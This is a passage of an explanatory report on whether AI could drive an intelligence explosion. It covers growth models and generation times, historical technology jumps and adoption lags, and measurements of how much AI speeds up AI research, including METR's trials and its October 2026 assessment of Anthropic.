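Training time is another constraint. A leading model can take months to train, and an improved method doesn't help AI research until a model that includes it is running. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They also point out that developers can improve a model's tools and instructions without retraining it. Davidson and Houlden's results change little when they allow for retraining.

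Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI to the better AI it helps to build. Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, improvements arrive in steps, and this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

If every loop takes at least a month, at most twelve can happen in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so AI ability stays finite at every date, even if each gain is far larger than the last. A vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up, requires infinitely many loops in a finite time. Loop times must therefore shrink toward zero quickly enough to have a finite total. They do if each loop takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, but not if successive loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because those times add up without limit.

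If each doubling took 93 percent as long as the last, growth would approach an asymptote, and the fiftieth doubling would take about 21 hours. Unless single loops began to produce many doublings each, the company would by then have to devise, train and deploy a new system in less than a day. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the program that gives a model its tools can take seconds, but such short loops affect only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements soon. Improving the main training stage takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

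Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is a special case in the continuous equations, but it becomes the usual form of an intelligence explosion once Ord includes generation times. He describes a plausible sequence in which AI progress starts as exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as automation shortens the loop. When the loop can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off.

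The lack of an asymptote is only mildly reassuring. If the loop shortened to one week and each loop doubled efficiency, efficiency would double 52 times in a year, which is nearly all of the 16 years' worth of progress that Davidson and Houlden set as an upper limit. The length of a takeoff depends much more on the shortest achievable generation time than on whether the curve is a true hyperbola. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report this generation time.

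His analysis also weakens the evidence from *r*. An *r* above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but the outcome depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has measured. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent would look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the growing quantity would never become infinite.

### When AI does part of the work

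The models so far begin with AI that can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's AI, which does part of it, already produces a self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply *r* by the increase in research effort from more capable AI and by the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and research inputs have roughly tripled, which gives an *r* of 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

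The observed figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that one of its models made them four times as productive. Growth of 9 percent per point over 16 points gives that factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Labor is also only one input to research, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. This suggests the loop was well below the threshold.

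There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the 9 percent is an average. If early models helped little and recent ones helped a great deal, the latest points could be worth more than 15 percent each, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Second, their calculation dates from September 2026, two months before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, covering the whole process of developing a model, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold only 7 percent, below the observed figure. But inputs may also have grown faster, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AI coding tools' share of its research computing had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation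 is therefore most useful for identifying which numbers companies would need to publish.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate, without the same acceleration in most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that feed back into AI research narrow capabilities and those that raise economic output broad ones. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the loop to continue. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or medical treatment works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in less orderly fields. Narrow progress could still spread if, for instance, it led to models that can learn new jobs from a few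 examples.

A similar imbalance within AI research could cause what they call growth spurts. If AI could improve only some of the processes that go into building a model, the others would become bottlenecks. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI could improve those too. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

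The choice of measure can hide such limits. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Ord notes that the horizon could become infinite if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Tadepalli applies to AI research the distinction between doing more kinds of work and doing the same work more efficiently. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI therefore has to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all,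 and efficiency, how much of that work it completes with a given amount of computing power. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do become weak links. If efficiency lags, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that was still too long for it. The resulting estimate for capability is 3.45.

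Tadepalli then varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases. That share depends on the ranges chosen, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Accounting for the need for experiments and training, which the model omits, would make an explosion harder. If research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.84.

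The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the cases. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined. A different weakness of the capability estimate is that it treats length as the only thing that makes a research task hard. If AI could write a long program but couldn't choose a good research question, the remaining human work would shrink more slowly than METR's tasks suggest.

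### Linked loops

In practice, chips and money would increase as AI improved, because more capable AI earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce more capable AI. It can also help design better chips. Eth and Davidson's report cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative hardware research had led to about seven doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, or five for recent AI chips. These estimates are higher than most for software, but they may be somewhat too high, and new chips take much longer to reach users than new code.

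Cunningham and colleagues combine such loops, drawing on a 2026 paper by Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone may be strong enough together. Cunningham and colleagues' version adds the strength of the software loop to that of the loops running through revenue, chips and data, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. With their observed figure of 9 percent a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the other loops would need to supply more than about 0.4. Nobody has measured those other loops well. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still provide most of the money for new computing power, so spending depends on expectations as much as on what current models can do.

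Takeoff speed depends heavily on which loops bring the total above 1. If the software loop is strong enough alone, AI could improve enormously within months, before much of the change appeared in world output. If an acceleration also needs the economic loops, it can go no faster than companies can build chip factories, data centers and power plants, and customers' spending on AI would already be financing that construction.

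## How abruptly earlier technologies advanced and spread

Most equations used to model AI research treat progress as smooth and leave out the time customers need to put better AI to use. Earlier technologies provide evidence on both points. A few leaped far ahead of the previous trend on some technical measure, but even very important technologies took decades to make the whole economy more productive.

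### Jumps in technical progress

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020. The researchers listed inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, such as the cotton gin, penicillin and nuclear weapons, and looked for measures with enough historical data to check. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 fields, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

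The team expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Korzekwa (2020), a member of the team, uses suspension bridges as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 meters, or about 3.8 meters a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 meters, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate. Only two years had passed, so the bridge came about 130 years early. The team counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". Noisy or sparse data can produce an apparent jump by chance, so they also judged which jumps clearly broke from the earlier trend.

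They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large jumps were also clear breaks, and ten events caused all 14. On average, a trend had roughly a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump in any year, and such jumps accounted for 14 percent of its total progress.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the team chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats the rates as a loose upper bound. But some records covered only short periods, so the team may have missed jumps in the trends it chose.

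Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The atomic bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts them about 7,000 years ahead of the trend and attributes the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a chain reaction concerns a different jump, namely how suddenly a pile of nuclear fuel becomes reactive as people add to it.

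AI Impacts estimates in *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* that the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, advanced the speed of short messages by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Until then, messages had gone by ship, which took more than a week. But the cable needed about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after six weeks, and there was no permanent one until 1866.

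### What the large jumps had in common

Several of the jumps occurred when steady progress crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When two pilots made the flight in 1919, they traveled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft separately could have predicted this jump. Four of the ten events involved speed across the Atlantic.

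AI could produce jumps in the same way. A bookkeeping system that makes slightly fewer mistakes each month may be useless to a company until its error rate is low enough for auditors to accept. It may then replace much of a department.

Other large jumps came from a new physical principle, as with nuclear fission, or from a decision to build something extravagant, as with the steamship *Great Eastern*. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend fitted the navy's ships better than the exponential one, but it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. In fact, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

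Jumps were also much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as size, than in measures of overall performance. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that qualities people work hard to improve advance steadily. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more, although the study had only two years of earlier results for image recognition.

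### A technical jump is not an economic one

Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than conventional explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including the bomb program's factories and research. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost may improve more smoothly than other measures because people care most about it and find many small savings. Penicillin likewise caused no abrupt change in the trend of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling.

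Electricity worked in the laboratory long before it affected the economy. According to DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, factories took nearly half a century to reorganize around the dynamo after its invention in the 1870s. David (1990) found that only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, and that productivity growth in Britain and the United States slowed between 1890 and 1913.

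The delay in factories came from how they distributed power. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, which dictated where the machines could stand. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor kept this arrangement and brought only modest gains. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work. Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email* that this change took decades, though it looks obvious now. By 1930, electricity supplied 80 percent of the power used in American manufacturing, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

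Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity surged only in the late 1990s. Even so, the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that computing produced economic gains faster than steam, which had a substantial effect on British growth only after 1830.

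Economists attribute part of this lag to complementary investment, meaning the new buildings, software, skills and procedures that make an invention useful. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work. Output falls by 10 percent while they do so, and the statistics don't count the new procedures as output. If the redesign later makes everyone 30 percent more productive and the ten return to their old jobs, output rises to 30 percent above its original level. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. According to Exponential View (2026), Brynjolfsson believes the United States is now leaving the dip.

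Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that a new technology doesn't work. But people can also use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure, so it is convincing only where firms are visibly spending time and money on reorganization.

### Whether AI would have to wait for institutions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way, over decades. They call it "normal technology", meaning something as important as electricity and subject to similar delays. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers produce a new capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use these in their work, and finally business models, laws and norms change. The last stage is the slowest because many people have to agree. For example, air traffic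 control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI able to improve itself would still face these delays, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

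The main reply is that an AI, unlike a dynamo, might be able to redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that advanced systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve problems with their own deployment. A company with enough chips could also teach one AI a new procedure and have thousands of trained copies the same day.

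Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in his debate with Narayanan that superintelligent AI could fully automate the economy in about a year, rather than twenty. He started from the speed at which the United States converted car factories to aircraft production in the Second World War. He then assumed that superintelligence would be three to five times as fast, partly because SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as Boeing. He also expected governments to waive regulations for fear of losing a race with a rival country.

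Narayanan answered that a faster surgeon does little for a hospital if every other step takes as long as before, and that waiving the rules would be a political choice the public could oppose. The wartime comparison is also too favorable to Kokotajlo's case, because the American government was a guaranteed buyer for the aircraft and industry already had the engineers and much of the machinery.

AI workers would help most where a shortage of skilled people slows adoption, for example in connecting old databases or rewriting procedures. They would help less where a regulator has to approve a treatment or a town has to accept a power line. They might also make it easier to start a new firm than to reform an old one. A new translation agency run mostly by AI would have no existing managers to persuade, but a new hospital would still need a license.

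### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Individuals have taken up AI unusually fast. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that by May 2026, 62 percent of Americans said they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. This speed partly continues an older trend, since Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have been adopting new technologies ever more quickly.

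Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures show how many people have tried AI rather than how much they rely on it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. *AI as Normal Technology* cites figures showing that 40 percent of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, their total output would rise by at most 3.5 percent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise found that generative AI had only modest effects in labor-market data, despite larger gains in experiments.

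Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in at least one part of their business, based on a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or computer support. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* cites a much higher figure from Stanford's AI Index, 88 percent of organizations. Surveys differ in what they count as use and whom they ask, and the Census Bureau includes many very small firms. But the same index found that the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was still below 10 percent in nearly all business functions.

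One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and use of these models rose dramatically. OpenAI could remove this barrier by changing its product, but it can't change a hospital's liability rules that way.

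These data support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a tool that people operate. They can't yet settle the dispute, because Kokotajlo also expected slow adoption until superintelligence arrived, and both sides predicted in 2025 that the economy would look much the same in 2027. A more informative test would be whether firms reorganize their work faster when they give the job to AI agents than when they rely on consultants and staff.

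### Base rates when the technology does research

At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 percent a year, a given trend has about a 1 percent chance of a large, clear jump within a decade. That is a good reason to doubt a forecast that AI will make a century of progress in a single step, unless the forecaster can point to a threshold or a new principle.

AI Impacts' findings on earlier technologies are a weak reason to doubt a fast takeoff, because they concern jumps between one record and the next. If AI progress became ten times as fast and researchers recorded the best system once a year, the first new record would be nine years ahead of the earlier trend, too little to count as a jump. Similarly, around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the average yearly increase in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a linear trend through all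 earlier records.

Changes in the rate of progress are closer to what forecasters mean by takeoff, and they were more common. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that after a sudden advance in AI, people should expect faster progress rather than a return to the old trend.

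Even these rates date from a time when people did the research. Unlike a longer bridge, AI could help design its successors, since the IMF article describes it as probably both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. The historical rates therefore become less reliable as AI takes over research, while the lags in adoption should remain informative for longer.

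## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models heavily, so any effect of AI on research should appear there early. Forecasters most want to know the pace multiplier, which is how much faster overall AI progress is than a stated earlier rate. Labor uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes an individual researcher or engineer, is easier to study but usually much larger.

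### From faster workers to faster progress

Suppose an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code, and AI halves that time. The same work now takes six hours, so doubling the speed of coding makes the engineer only a third more productive. Overall progress speeds up by less than that, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

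pace of research = (labor uplift)<sup>0.55</sup> × (increase in computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

If everyone became a third more productive, like the engineer above, and computing power stayed the same, research would speed up by 17 percent. If AI doubled everyone's productivity at every part of the job, research would speed up by 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.5 times. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make everyone about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are judgments about how much each input matters, and if experiments limit research more than Greenblatt assumes, the same productivity gains would speed it up less.

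The formula gives only the immediate effect. Because improvements get harder to find, the pace would gradually fall back after a one-time uplift unless labor uplift or some other input kept growing.

### Controlled trials

The most direct way to measure labor uplift is to let people use AI for some tasks and not for others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists, split them into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether AI could be used on each task, and the developers recorded their screens as they worked.

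The abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the 246 tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 percent.

These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they needed less help than most people. They also mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. The slowdown therefore can't be used to estimate AI's effect today. The trial's more lasting finding is that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

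In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. For the 47 new developers, the speedup was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how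 long each task took.

This kind of selection can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no speedup. With that task included, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

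METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, or trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the rules, but even more of them might refuse to join, and a comparison group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

### Time horizons

METR also tests what models can do without human help. Most tests of AI become useless within a few years because models get nearly everything right, and scores on their harder replacements aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person one second to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and measured difficulty by the time a skilled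 person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This measure puts GPT-2 on the same scale as models that write complex programs.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in an update called Time Horizon 1.1. After that update, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, and Tadepalli's figure for the whole period since 2023 is 131 days (4.3 months), so the current doubling time is about four months. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly.

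A rising time horizon is evidence that AI can do more of the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in METR's original study, yet it was one of the models that slowed developers down in the 2025 trial. METR's test tasks come with clear instructions and a definite scoring method. Developers on a mature project also have to follow its conventions and satisfy its reviewers. Checking the work of a model that fails half the time can also take longer than doing the work by hand.

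The measure also gets more expensive as models improve. Someone has to do a task to establish that it takes a person a month, and METR would need many such tasks to estimate a month-long horizon with any precision.

### What companies report about themselves

Companies can observe their own staff without running a trial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

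Kwa shows that the figure is still informative. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and got no help with anything else, an eightfold increase in code implies an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work:

| How easily code substitutes for other work (elasticity) | Coding speedup per hour implied by eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
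|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made them extremely fast at it, which leaves most of their day for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speedup produces the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel out.

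The quality of the code is a bigger source of error. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although there was too little data to estimate this precisely. If code at Anthropic is equally wordy and AI helps less with important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Engineers may also use AI to write programs that contribute little to research and that they would not have written by hand. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. His estimate may be too low because it counts no benefit outside coding.

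Other measures from Anthropic are more striking but less directly tied to the overall pace of AI research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a narrow task whose results are easy to check, unlike choosing which experiment to run next.

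Staff surveys give higher figures than Kwa's. The median answer in a March 2026 Anthropic survey was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's guess is that the real figure was about 1.55.

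In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that could influence the replies. For its own survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of what they produced. This is more useful than asking how much faster they work, because someone could finish three times as many tasks but choose less important ones. According to Kwa, METR's respondents reported an uplift of about 2x.

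OpenAI and Google have published less about the overall pace. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but OpenAI found only a small recent increase in its own rate of progress. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. That figure shows how widely engineers use AI, but if writing code was never the main constraint on research, the share could rise to nearly all without much effect on research.

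### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers studied the company from August 12 to October 29. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 employees.

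METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

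Unreleased models account for part of the increase. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, the last of which finished training in September or October. TheZvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump, with the release of Mythos, followed by a return to the earlier rate.

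The result also depends on how one analyzes the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with different analysis choices, and only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The 1.4 figure matters because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of its later acceleration could be catching up with its rivals. However, the assessment covered only Anthropic, so METR may have lacked scores for other developers' latest unreleased models, which would make the combined figure too low.

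METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, because compute had not started growing any faster. Steady growth in compute still contributed to progress, but it can't explain a change in the pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That requires a labor uplift of about 2.7 under Greenblatt's formula, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are rough and the formula's exponents could be wrong.

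Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to each estimate.

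| Source of the estimate | Labor uplift | Implied pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess for Mythos | 1.55 | 1.3 |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

A twelvefold uplift would imply progress at almost four times the old rate, well above anything METR found. The polls and the measured 1.9 could both be right only if labor's exponent were about 0.26, less than half of Greenblatt's figure. More likely, employees are overestimating the uplift, perhaps because they think of the tasks on which AI helped most. The March survey has a similar problem, since it implies slightly more than a doubling of the pace, while in April Anthropic described the acceleration as well short of a doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

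METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Why the estimate remains uncertain

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data and kept some sensitive subjects out of the interviews. METR warns that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text). Even with the full evidence, METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret it.

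Mother Jones quotes a skeptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra was alarmed by the report's findings but also called for much more and better evidence. Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

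Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis.

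The dispute is partly about how openly Anthropic had described the acceleration before. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. That conclusion makes it less likely that METR simply repeated what the company wanted people to hear.

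The tests in METR's index are another weakness, because they consist mainly of tasks with easily verified answers, and companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Scores could therefore rise faster than the ability to choose research questions or interpret a confusing result. The index also depends more on a few hard tests as models reach the top of older ones. It has no natural unit, so ten points at the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some measures of progress have sped up further in recent months.

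The acceleration METR measured is hard to attribute to AI, because an earlier one shows that a new training method can almost double the pace of progress without AI speeding up the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. That acceleration was nearly as large as the one METR measured, though AI could contribute little to research at the time. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the acceleration it measured comes on top of most of the earlier one.

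AI also still works mainly as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. There were signs, however, that autonomous work would soon matter more. The current gain therefore comes mostly from people getting more done rather than from copies of AI working as additional researchers.

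### Whether a doubled pace can sustain itself

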